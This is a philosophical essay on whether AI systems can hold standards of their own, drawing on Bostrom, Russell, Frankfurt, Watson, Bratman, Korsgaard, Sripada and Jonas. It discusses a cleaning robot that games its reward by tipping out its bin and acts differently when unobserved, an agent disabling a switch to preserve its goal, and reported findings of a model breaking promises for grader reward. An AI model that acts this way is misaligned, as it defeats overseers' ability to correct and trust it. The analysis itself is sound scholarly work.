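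A system with unstable goals might also stabilise them itself. Suppose an agent makes 100 paperclips a day from Monday to Friday and cares only about stamps at weekends. On Friday it notices that it could spend half a day disabling the switch to stamps. It would lose 50 paperclips that day and gain 200 over the weekend, so it goes ahead. But on weekdays this agent is already a paperclip maximiser that cares about every future paperclip. Given that such an agent would protect its goal, the forum question is how it came to be one in the first place. An agent that cared only about the day's work, or that was glad to see its interests change, would have no reason to disable the switch.

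Omohundro argues that a system that can inspect and modify itself will try to give itself at least a well-defined utility function, because inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay a pound for each move and end up back where they started, £3 poorer. Bostrom points out, however, that an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. In any case, the example applies only to preferences that are inconsistent at one time, and not to those of a person who loved Memphis at 20 and Chicago at 40.

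The argument for goal preservation is sound for agents that already judge the whole future by one function, but it is weak evidence that trained systems will do so.

### Agents that are unsure of their objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that try to achieve what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed the consequences of this uncertainty in the off-switch game, where a robot that is unsure what a person wants can gain by letting that person veto its plan.

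Suppose a cleaning robot finds a pile of old newspapers in Ann's room. There is a 0.8 probability that she regards them as rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10. If she is keeping them, throwing them out is worth −20. Throwing them out at once therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If Ann knows what she wants and can veto the action, letting her decide has a higher expected value, 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot knows where the newspapers are and what will happen if it picks them up, and is unsure only how good or bad that would be.

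The advantage of 4 is the probability of a mistake, 0.2, multiplied by the 20 points a mistake would lose. If Ann lets the robot throw out dozens of similar piles, the probability of a mistake might fall to 0.01 and the advantage to 0.2. If interrupting her loses half a point, the robot will then go ahead without asking. A robot that was certain what she wanted would gain nothing from a veto, which is why Russell wants the uncertainty to remain.

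Unlike the original cleaning robot, this robot can reject +1 per item as an objective for a good reason. It might begin by thinking that Ann probably wants as many items collected as possible. Then it tips out its bin, hears her groan, and concludes that she probably wants a clean floor.

It has also done so by a standard that never changes. If θ stands for a hypothesis about what Ann wants, and u_θ for the utility function that would be right if the hypothesis were true, the robot picks the action with the highest value of

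Σ P(θ | evidence) × u_θ(action)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. Evidence can change the probability of each one, but the robot cannot evaluate whether it should be giving Ann what she wants. Its designers also supplied the rule it uses to learn from her groans. In this respect it is like the robot with the extra program that rejected double rewards, though its test is much more flexible.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, welcome Russell's proposal but want to go further, with machines that judge for themselves which ends are good by responding to reasons for adopting them. People sometimes want things that aren't good. If Ann wants help poisoning a neighbour's tree, a robot built on Russell's proposal may become quite certain of this and fetch the poison. Wright and Sparks also say that a machine which fails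 to do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, however well it satisfies people's preferences. This claim is partly a decision about how to use the word "intelligent". It doesn't show how to build a machine that can judge ends, or that machines without this ability would be less powerful.

A machine that aims to do whatever there is most reason to do also has a fixed objective, one level up. But this is a weaker objection here than it was against the robot that serves Ann. That robot has to ignore any criticism of Ann's wishes that she doesn't share, whereas this machine would have to take every sound criticism of its goals into account, including criticisms of how it had interpreted its top-level objective. Its designers might still have given it a crude test for what is worthwhile, such as a list of approved activities, and then its judgement would be no better than the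 list. But a fixed top-level objective doesn't by itself rule out a standpoint, since people can't step outside all their ways of reasoning at once either.

### Can reasoning alone condemn a goal?

Ann's robot gives up an objective because it cares about what Ann wants. David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, so giving up an objective would always depend on caring about something else. Learning that a mushroom is poisonous will stop a person eating it only if they want to avoid being poisoned.

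Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, developed a related view about reasons in a 1979 essay. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. In one of his examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix tonic with petrol that he thinks is gin. The man has no reason to drink the mixture, because nothing he wants would lead him to drink it if he knew the facts. Williams called reasons that connect with a person's motives in this way internal reasons, and he doubted that there were any others.

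A paperclip maximiser can deliberate perfectly and still never reach a reason of this kind to spare people. Deliberation will correct its mistakes about wire and machinery, but cannot lead it from wanting paperclips to caring about people for their own sake. On Williams's view, an observer may call the machine dangerous or its goal dreadful, but would be wrong to say that the machine has a reason to stop.

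But Williams thought deliberation could be more than a search for means. It can include imagining vividly what an outcome would be like, working out what a vague aim amounts to, and noticing that two aims conflict. These methods are no use to a system that has only one, clearly defined goal. But a system that cared about clean rooms, honesty and Ann's comfort might find that chasing its collection target made it dishonest and made Ann miserable, and so have an internal reason to give the target up. It could criticise any of its concerns in light of the others, and none would have to be final.

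Immanuel Kant held that any rational agent must act only on principles that it could will everyone to follow, whatever it wants. Christine Korsgaard has developed this idea into an account of reflective endorsement. Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, may hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them. If either view is right, a machine might find that its goal was wrong without starting from any other goal.

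Bostrom's orthogonality thesis seems to conflict with this hope, since it allows almost any level of intelligence to go with almost any final goal. Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom says he doesn't need it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, he argues, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them. He adds that high intelligence might not bring those beliefs with it, or that engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it worked like human beliefs and desires.

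Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but says such a man could still be excellent at predicting, planning and finding means to his ends.

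This defence succeeds because its claim is so limited. Even if Kant is right that no fully rational agent would turn people into paperclips, Bostrom could still be right that a brilliant planner might. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often treat this possibility in principle as if it made hostile AI likely. That criticism is fair, because how often brilliant planners will have such goals depends on how people build and train AI systems.

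### Could a machine understand everything except its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument that AI threatens humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent machines could escape human control requires general intelligence, the kind people have, only greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal.

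Müller and Cannon point out that general intelligence includes being able to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Those who warn about AI also assume that a machine can step back when they imagine a program for the board game Go realising that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a program capable of these thoughts could never reach the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go.

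Häggström replies that the program could consider the thought but would not accept it. If winning is its only goal, then "better" means "leads to more wins", and it is false that keeping a promise is better when the number of wins stays the same. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, including this one.

This gives the program a strange understanding of the word. A program that had talked to people would know that they don't mean "leads to more wins" when they say keeping promises is better, much as an atheist can know what a church counts as a sin. Häggström then considers meanings that don't depend on the program's goal, for example that an act is bad if it increases suffering. The program could then agree that killing everyone would be very bad in this sense and still keep planning to do it.

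Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight without moral motivation. They question whether this is possible, and whether a superintelligent AI without motivation would threaten humanity. But the Go program would be strongly motivated to win. It would lack only the further motive that the insight would give most people.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. They learn facts and values together, from text in which people usually approve of good acts and condemn bad ones. If a prompt begins "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". Heylighen thinks it writes plans in the same way, by choosing plausible next steps. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will look for efficient machinery and never suggest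 using people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training would make that step plausible.

He makes a good point about how values can affect a plan. A model doesn't have to list every possible step and score each one against a moral rule, because it may never generate many of the terrible ones. But his argument is about what one training method tends to produce, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. A language model with unusual goals would be compatible with both.

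Developers also continue to train language models after the models have learned to predict text. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had presumably read a lot of writing that condemns broken promises, yet it usually broke its own promises when it expected the grader to reward doing so. The setting was artificial, but the result shows that a model can learn what people think of an act without that knowledge reliably controlling what it does. Heylighen himself accepts that a model might turn to something like blackmail to help a user, and says that models need training to prevent this.

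If he is right that language models absorb many human values, their many concerns would put them in a much better position than a paperclip maximiser to find an internal reason against an objective that someone gave them. Whether today's models act on such reasons is an empirical question, and experimenters have begun to measure how far the models resist changes to their values.

### Knowing that a goal is bad and being moved by it

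Suppose the cleaning robot has learned enough to explain why tipping out its bin is pointless, and to predict that Ann will think so too. If its planner still ranks plans only by the number of items collected, this knowledge affects its behaviour only where it helps predict that number.

When Ann is at home, the knowledge may make a large difference. If she would switch the robot off the first time it tipped out its bin, the tipping plan would end after 10 items instead of 91. Stopping when the floor is clean also yields 10 items and lets the robot collect more tomorrow, so it stops. It starts tipping again when Ann goes away for a week, although anyone who watched it while she was home might have thought it had come to see the point of a clean room.

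The robot may resemble a smoker who lights up despite knowing that smoking is bad for him, but the smoker's knowledge usually has some influence on him, so he might hide the packet or feel relieved when the shop is shut. The robot's belief that tipping is pointless has no influence of its own. Its designers could give it some by taking off two points each time the robot does something it believes to be pointless. The robot would still tip out its bin when it had time to collect at least three of the ten items again, because they would earn more points than it lost. A bigger penalty would stop it, but the penalty would then be part of the objective. A pure maximiser can't be influenced by the belief that its whole objective is bad unless the objective already gives that belief some weight.

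A trained system need not be a pure maximiser, so an experimenter has to test how it behaves. The experimenter could first convince the robot that Ann is away and will never find out what it does. If it still refuses to tip out its bin, it isn't doing so to avoid being switched off, but it may just have a habit of not tipping. The experimenter could then give the robot a reason to tip the bin by telling it that Ann needs the rubbish spread out so that she can look for a lost ring. A robot that refused because tipping was pointless should now be willing to do it once, and should stop when she has found the ring.

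## What makes a standard one's own?

A standard can be one's own even if it came from somewhere else. Otherwise nobody would have standards of their own, since people get hunger and fear from evolution and most of their early opinions from their parents and teachers. A robot that refused to tip out its bin because it regarded tipping as pointless would also have got that opinion from somewhere. Its designers might have written it in, or the robot might have picked it up from text that people wrote.

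An upbringing can also leave people with attitudes that are not really theirs. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes someone who was raised to think divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it despite seeing no reason to stay married. The packer's dislike of breakages is different, because she would defend it if anyone asked. Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson, Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard have given influential accounts of this difference. Their accounts are about people, but each describes a structure that engineers could try to build.

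### A robot with a second scorer

Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot give it a second scorer, a program that rates reward functions instead of plans. For each reward function, the program calculates how many extra points the robot could get by undoing its work after clearing the floor, and subtracts that number from the function's rating. With ten items in the bin and 90 steps left, the robot could raise "items collected" from 10 to 91 by repeatedly tipping the items out and collecting them again, so the program subtracts 81. The alternative, "rubbish left at the end of the day", deducts a point for every item still on the floor. Tipping can't raise that score, because a clear floor already gets the maximum of 0. The program therefore subtracts nothing, and the robot replaces the old function with this one.

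A reward of zero for everything would pass the same test, so the designers also require any reward function to give more points for cleaning a dirty room than for ignoring it. Under its new objective, the robot could still tip out its bin and pick everything up again before the day ends. But it would earn no extra points by doing so, and the designers have programmed it to break ties by doing less work.

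A planner that maximised only the number of items collected would normally act to prevent changes to that goal. Here it can't, because the designers let the second scorer control which function the planner uses. As with the simpler program that rejected double rewards, it remains unclear whether the evaluation is the robot's own or still its designers'.

### Preferring one motive to another

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compares three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on that desire. When he gives in to the craving, he can say he took the drug against his will. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

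A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Wanting to have a desire is not enough, since a doctor might want to feel a craving so that he can understand his patients, yet have no wish to act on it. The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain by forming a second-order volition, which makes that desire more truly his own. The wanton has no second-order volitions, though he may be very good at working out how to get the drug. The original cleaning robot was a wanton in this sense, because it planned well but had no preference about what moved it.

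To build Frankfurt's structure, engineers would need to give the robot at least two motives, a preference about which should prevail, and some way for that preference to affect the outcome. A list of possible reward functions is not quite enough, because Frankfurt holds that someone can want a desire to move them only if they already have that desire. Suppose the planner adds up both scores, each multiplied by a weight, and the second scorer starts moving all the weight to rubbish left, but a fault stops it halfway. With a weight of a half on each score, stopping after one round of cleaning is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Tipping out the bin and cleaning up again eight times also leaves the floor clear, but is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45. The robot therefore tips out its bin, acting on a motive that its second-order preference opposes, much like the unwilling addict.

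Once engineers repair the fault, the robot has the motive it prefers to have. On Frankfurt's account, this seems to make the new standard its own, provided that a machine can have desires at all. He uses "want" broadly enough that a person can want something without feeling anything about it. He also does not require second-order volitions to be moral or even well considered, so the robot's crude test would not disqualify it.

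Watson objects that a person could also be a wanton about her second-order desires. They are only further desires, and putting one above another doesn't explain why the higher one represents her own standpoint. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need support too, and so on without end. The robot has the same problem. Nothing in it ranks this test for reward functions above any other, and if a third scorer rated such tests, nothing would support that scorer either.

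Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He said that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that a man who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work has no further question to answer. Watson objected that stopping there is arbitrary. Frankfurt later added the condition, summarised in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), that the person must be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning roughly that she has no inclination to change it. This stops the regress, since lacking an inclination isn't another desire. But the robot satisfies the condition too easily. It has no inclination to change its second scorer because it has no means of objecting to the scorer, and the same is true of a thermostat and its setting. A person's satisfaction tells us more because she could have had doubts.

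David Velleman looked for a motive that an agent could never disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Alfred Mele replied that no desire can fill the agent's role, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. Engineers might make a similar mistake by adding a top-level program to a robot and treating that program as the robot itself.

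### Valuing and wanting

Watson's own account does not use levels. He describes a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson therefore distinguishes what motivates a person from what she judges worth doing. Her judgements of worth make up her valuational system, which he describes as her standpoint. She acts freely to the extent that these judgements determine what she does.

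As he explains the distinction, Hume thinks reason helps a person calculate how to get what she wants but doesn't tell her what is valuable. Plato thinks reason also judges what is valuable, and that such judgements can themselves move a person to act. The cleaning robot's planner only does the kind of calculation Hume describes.

The second scorer doesn't obviously change this. It checks whether a reward function has a certain flaw, but it doesn't judge that a clean room is worth having or that wasted effort is bad. Watson wouldn't give weight to its position above the planner, because he thinks that people evaluate courses of action before they evaluate their desires. The packer sees that rushing a fragile order is a bad idea, and this gives her a reason not to let the quota move her. The robot works in the opposite order, finding fault with the reward function first and giving up tipping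 as a result.

A robot that fit Watson's account better would compare clean rooms, flat batteries and noisy evenings directly, and reach an overall judgement about what to do. It would reject "items collected" because that function recommends tipping, which it had already judged to be a waste of time. To resemble people, it would also need a source of motivation besides these judgements, such as habits left over from training. Watson thinks animals are moved only by appetites and passions, and God would be moved only by judgement, but people are moved by both, and the two can conflict.

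Watson admits that it is hard to say what distinguishes a judgement of worth from a strong preference. He suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles that she would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. He also accepts that a supposed value that never inclined her to act would not be one of her values. An engineer could test a machine for something similar by checking whether it defends the same ends under different kinds of pressure, and whether those ends guide its behaviour as well as its answers.

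People can also wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best. A student may go dancing the night before an exam even though she thinks it unwise, without feeling that an alien impulse has taken her over. Watson later raised this kind of difficulty. One reply is that she values dancing, and Watson's account allows people to value activities that appeal to them only because of their appetites. But she still ranks sleep higher that night, so the reply doesn't fully explain why going out seems so much her own choice. Judgements about what is best may be only part of a standpoint.

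### Policies that last

Bratman puts more weight on time. In the abstract of *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), where he set out his account, he notes that people reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as agents who persist over time. Some of these policies concern which desires to treat as reasons. For example, a manager might make it a policy to give her irritation no weight when she assesses her staff, even though she will still feel it.

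Bratman calls these self-governing policies. They represent the manager's own standpoint because they help to connect her earlier and later decisions into one life, and because they determine what counts as a reason when she deliberates. This gives him an answer to the regress, since a policy gets its authority from these roles and doesn't need a higher policy to authorise it. The policy must also not conflict with her other self-governing policies, and she can reconsider it later.

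In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and he can't rank one above the other. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and goes. Each decision follows from something he values, so he may be governing himself both times. But Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision. By contrast, a law student who finds conclusive reasons to switch from criminal law to tort law should switch, and her plan to get a law degree still connects what she does before and after.

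It therefore matters what happens after the robot's second scorer has made its choice. Both "rubbish left at the end of the day" and "hours with a clear floor" would pass its test, but the first favours a single round in the evening and the second favours patrolling all day. If the second scorer chose between them at random every hour, each choice would be acceptable, but the robot might patrol until noon, wait all afternoon and then patrol the hall when it should be doing its evening round. On Bratman's account, the robot has a better claim to its standard if it records that items collected no longer count, plans its weeks around that decision and reconsiders it only when it learns something new. Engineers could build all of this, but a robot that just overwrites one function with another lacks most of it.

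Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, doubts that stable intentions always come with actions that are truly one's own. He gives the example of an unwilling addict who makes plans. Such a man might arrange his whole month around buying the drug and have perfectly stable intentions. Bratman can reply that planning how to satisfy a craving differs from having a policy of treating it as a reason. The addict could plan his purchases carefully and still refuse to count the craving as a reason to take the drug. This reply seems right, but it means that good planning is not enough to make a standard one's own, and that an observer needs to know what a system treats as a reason when it plans.

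Watson had also objected that people usually deliberate about the world and not about their desires. According to *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks self-reflective agents must do both, because they care about what to want even while they act on their desires. Designers could perhaps leave policies about desires out of a robot whose motives never conflicted.

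### Stepping back from a desire

Korsgaard starts from people's ability to notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. Unlike a hungry animal, a hungry person can ask whether her hunger is a reason to eat now. Unless she stops reflecting, she can't act until she has an answer. For Korsgaard, calling something a reason means saying that it survives this scrutiny.

In one of Korsgaard's examples, a lawyer finds that a dead client made a later will, which leaves his money to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. She disapproves of the idea of destroying it, but she believes that people disapprove of such acts only because they usually do harm, and that this one would do good. Her disapproval no longer seems to her a reason not to do it. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop there, since she could equally ask whether the usefulness of medical research is a reason.

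Korsgaard thinks such questions end in a principle that the person sees as expressing who she is. People value themselves under certain descriptions, such as friend, parent or psychiatrist, which Korsgaard calls practical identities. Somebody who values herself as a psychiatrist does not need a further argument for keeping her patients' secrets, because revealing them would betray what she takes herself to be.

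A gangster could value himself as a gangster, and Korsgaard accepts that this part of her argument doesn't establish which identity a person should have. She replies that some identities are less optional than others. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, she argues that people can't act without reasons, that their humanity is the source of those reasons, and that anyone who acts must therefore value their own humanity. She needs a further argument to show that they must also value other people's humanity. But the gangster is less of a problem if we are asking only whether his standard is his own, because it can still be his own even if it is bad.

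The robot with the second scorer fits this account poorly. It can reject a reward function that rewards it for undoing finished work, but it can't assess whether that is a good reason to reject one. It also has no conception of itself that the test could express. A better candidate would have a description of its role, such as keeping Ann's house in order. It would use this description to assess its goals and its tests for goals, and it could reconsider the description too.

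In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just watch the rest of the person believe and act. The question may seem odd because reflection and action are so closely connected in people, but in a robot the engineers decide whether to connect them. If they disconnect the second scorer from the planner, the scorer will go on rating reward functions and the planner will go on cleaning or tipping. So the robot, unlike people on Korsgaard's view, doesn't need reasons in order to act. It might still be able to act on them if its designers leave the scorer connected to the planner.

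Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, denies that a machine could choose for itself which incentive to act on. On this view, machines always follow whichever incentive best satisfies their performance measures, as people programmed them to. That is true of a planner with a fixed score, but it would need a separate argument for a network that has learned several goals in training. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, is more open to the possibility. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and revise or endorse them accordingly. He assumes that the system need not be conscious to do this, though he grants that the assumption is controversial.

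### If someone else implants the standard

All these accounts are mainly about how a person's attitudes fit together, and someone else could have arranged those attitudes. Imagine the warehouse hires a surgeon to operate on the packer's brain while she sleeps. She wakes up loving her quota and glad that it motivates her. She judges it worthwhile, makes a lasting policy of putting it first, and values herself as the fastest packer in the building. She might now satisfy all four accounts, but most people would say the surgeon had replaced her standard with the manager's.

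Frankfurt was willing to accept such cases. In a footnote, he considers a willing addict whose addiction was deliberately caused by someone else. He says both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. This is consistent, and it is plausible that the packer would be responsible for what she did next, but less plausible that her values were still fully her own.

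Historical accounts of autonomy therefore ask how a person came to have an attitude. John Christman asks whether she would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. Mele asks whether the process bypassed her capacity to control her own values. The surgery fails both tests, because the packer would have objected and had no chance to assess what the surgeon gave her. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) groups Christman and Mele with Gerald Dworkin and describes their approach as an alternative to Frankfurt's and Bratman's answers to the regress. If the right history makes a value hers, she does not need an endless series of higher values to support it.

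But parents begin to shape a child's values long before the child can assess anything, so an account that required her to approve every step in forming her values would leave adults with no values of their own. It is more reasonable to require that her upbringing leave her able to question the values it gave her. The packer's upbringing did that, since she could have come to think that breakages don't matter, but the surgery may have taken the ability away.

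The designers of the cleaning robot didn't override any earlier values when they wrote the second scorer, because the robot had none. In this respect they were more like parents than like the surgeon. But they gave the robot no way to question the scorer afterwards. A different robot might begin with no such test and, after months of flat batteries and complaints from Ann, work out for itself that rewards for undoing finished work lead to trouble. That robot would have a better claim to the test, even if the two behaved identically from then on.

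In *Autonomy*, Wheeler describes an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden that gives credit for this kind of history. Boden asks how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct it, how far those mechanisms emerge from within instead of following an outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Experience alone is not enough to make a standard the agent's own, though. The robot that learned to collect white things also had its own history, but it could not reconsider its interest in them.

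### Only a larger fixed objective?

Someone might object that the second scorer changes nothing important. It gives each reward function r a rating, S(r). The robot picks the r with the highest rating, then the plan that scores highest on that r. Since S never changes, the robot still has a fixed objective, only a more complicated one.

Sripada (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, develops this thought into an argument that no agent with a reinforcement learning architecture can be truly morally responsible for what it does. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes might choose grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where an action leads. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it can't choose grapes over cheese. It also can't learn to rank grapes higher, because its learning uses the reward function to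 measure success. The same holds if the agent's reward function favours something bad over something good, so Sripada concludes that it would be inappropriate to blame the agent for pursuing the bad thing.

Sripada considers several ways out. Putting the agent in a much larger and more complicated world doesn't help, because the same reward function still guides it. Making some of its choices random only makes it harder to predict. A higher-order reward function could let it choose between ordinary ones, as the second scorer does, but that function is itself fixed and limits the choice.

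A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. The agent might start with the principle of deceiving people whenever this serves its interests, realise that it couldn't rationally will everyone to do the same, and give the principle up. Sripada replies that another agent, which started with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require, could follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion without being moved to give up the principle.

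Sripada points out that experience changes an agent's value estimates but not its reward function. This blocks the last way out, the idea that agents with different reward functions might converge on the right aims as people converge on the truth by learning from evidence. Two people who start with different opinions about whether a coin is biased will come to agree if they watch enough tosses, provided that neither started out certain. But their opinions correspond to an agent's value estimates. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores those opinions for accuracy, and no number of tosses will change that rule.

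This is convincing about agents that choose by a fixed reward function, but less convincing about everything that reinforcement learning produces. The robot that learned to collect white things could know that a banana skin would have earned it a point in training and still drive past it. That would be a mistake only by its trainers' measure of success, which need not be the robot's own.

Sripada calls it an open empirical question whether people have a reinforcement learning architecture too. If they do, the argument implies that they are not truly responsible either. Whether it also implies that people have no standpoint on their goals depends on what "a larger fixed objective" means.

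In a loose sense, everyone might have a fixed objective. Some enormously complicated rule might describe how the packer will respond to anything that could happen to her, including how she will change her mind. The rule would be fixed, but she would not be trying to achieve it, so calling it her objective would be misleading. In a stricter sense, a system has a fixed objective if some part of it determines every change in its standards and nothing the system learns can count against that part. The second scorer has such a part, and an engineer could point to it in the code. Whether people have anything similar depends on how their brains work.

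Responsibility may also require more than a standpoint does. Many people would hesitate to blame a man who grew up in a violent cult and never met an outsider, but they could still accept that he had his own views about what the cult told him to do.

### Standards that can revise one another

Watson says that a person can disown some of her ends only from the standpoint of others she still accepts. She can't disown all of them at once, because she would have nothing left to judge by. This suggests that a person's standards could form a web, in which she can revise any of them in light of the rest. That would avoid both an endless series of levels and a top level that she can't question.

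Imagine a robot with three standards: help Ann, look after people's belongings and don't undo finished work. Each starts with a weight of 1. In each case, every standard counts for or against an action, and the robot does whatever has more weight behind it. Any standard on the losing side then loses a tenth of its weight.

One evening Ann thinks that her ring is in the bin. Helping her and looking after belongings both favour tipping it out, and the rule about finished work opposes it, so the robot tips it out by 2 to 1. The weight of the losing rule falls to 0.9. A week later, Ann asks the robot to throw away some letters that her housemate Ben has just sorted. The only standard in favour is helping Ann, with a weight of 1, and the standards against total 1.9. The robot refuses, and the weight of helping Ann also falls to 0.9. The robot with the second scorer could not have learned from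 the ring in this way, because it would have marked down any reward function that rewarded tipping out the bin, whatever the reason.

The rule that takes off a tenth is not a new fixed objective, even though the designers chose it, because the robot isn't trying to achieve anything by it. If the robot were aiming for agreement among its standards, it would do best to delete two of them, since a single standard has nothing to conflict with. It shows no tendency to do that. The rule also doesn't settle what the robot will end up caring about, because that depends on the standards it starts with and the cases it meets.

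However, the robot can't criticise the rule, which is a limitation. A more capable robot might notice that it was giving up good standards too quickly, and start taking off a hundredth instead. People do something similar when they stop trusting decisions they make in anger. They have to rely on some standards to judge the others, but they needn't rely on the same ones every time.

A web of standards does not guarantee good results. If speed and tidiness override care for belongings 20 times in a row, care for belongings will keep only about 12% of its weight, however important it was. The remaining standards may then be perfectly consistent and still be dreadful. Designers who want guarantees about what a machine will do, as Nayebi does, have good reason to prefer a hierarchy with a fixed top, even if it gives the machine less of a standpoint.

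Wheeler's conditions for full autonomy go beyond Boden's. He says a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and adapt it in the light of experience and evidence. He leaves open what would make the plan the agent's own, and whether such planning requires consciousness. He suggests starting with the easier question of whether an AI system could take on new values, desires and beliefs in response to evidence and let them govern its behaviour. Some researchers think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as new evidence arrives, and AI systems already use such methods.

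Sripada's point about the coin applies here too. Evidence can change how probable it is that a value is good only if the agent has some way to tell what counts in the value's favour. In a web, the agent can use its other standards to tell. Suppose a robot plans its life around keeping Ann's house spotless, then learns that its cleaning keeps Ben awake. This can count against the plan only if the robot already cares about Ben, or about something else that his lack of sleep affects.

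## Must a system be alive for anything to matter to it?

The cleaning robot can count Ben's lost sleep as a reason against its plan only if it already cares about something that the lost sleep affects. People have some concerns from birth. A newborn baby needs milk and warmth, and nobody has to tell it to want them. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that all concern begins with needs like these, because a living thing must keep acting to go on existing. The biologist Francisco Varela, and later the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, developed this idea into an account of how even a bacterium could have standards of its own. If such standards can come only from the effort to stay alive, the robot cannot acquire any.

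### Good and bad for a bacterium

Unlike a pebble, which can remain a pebble without doing anything, a bacterium constantly takes in material, builds it into its body and gets rid of waste. Its matter therefore keeps changing while the bacterium carries on. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) quote Jonas's remark that an organism would no longer be alive if it ever became the same as the sum of its matter. Jonas concluded that organisms exist only because of what they do.

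A candle flame also lasts only while matter passes through it, so this description is too broad. Varela and Humberto Maturana, working in Chile in the early 1970s, narrowed it with the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct unit. In a bacterium, enzymes help make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. A flame melts the wax that feeds it, but it makes neither the wax nor the wick, and it has no membrane.

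The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can swim towards sugar without detecting where the sugar is. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that it detects only whether the concentration rises or falls as it moves. While the concentration is rising, the bacterium tends to keep swimming in the same direction. When the concentration falls, it soon tumbles and sets off in a new one. It gradually climbs towards the sugar, which gives it the energy and material it needs to keep producing itself. Reaching the sugar is good for the bacterium and drifting into poison is bad for it, whatever a scientist watching it hopes will happen.

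In *Agency, goals, and perspective*, Lewis reports a more everyday example from a talk by the philosopher Denis Walsh. Chocolate is bad for dogs. This is a fact about how chocolate affects a dog's body, and it did not exist before dogs did. Still, chocolate will make a dog sick even if its owner believes it is harmless.

Oil seems to be good for a car engine in much the same way that sugar is good for a bacterium, since an engine without oil will seize up whatever the driver thinks. A defender of Jonas can reply that a seized engine has failed only by the standards of people who wanted to drive somewhere. The metal can sit in a scrapyard for decades without doing anything to preserve itself. A starved bacterium falls apart because the activity that sugar supported held it together.

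Weber and Varela claim that even the simplest organisms have a subjective perspective. They accept that a biochemist can describe a cell entirely from the outside, but they follow Jonas in thinking that people know from their own lives what striving is and can recognise it in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas also held that cybernetics, the science of self-controlling systems, had failed to explain purpose, and that experience, not scientific explanation, shows purpose to be real.

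Critics call this anthropomorphism, and their worry is reasonable. A person running from a fire and a bacterium changing direction may have nothing in common except that both move away from danger. But the argument about standards does not depend on the claim about experience. Sugar could be good for a bacterium, by a standard that comes from the bacterium's own organisation, even if it feels nothing.

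### Responding before it is too late

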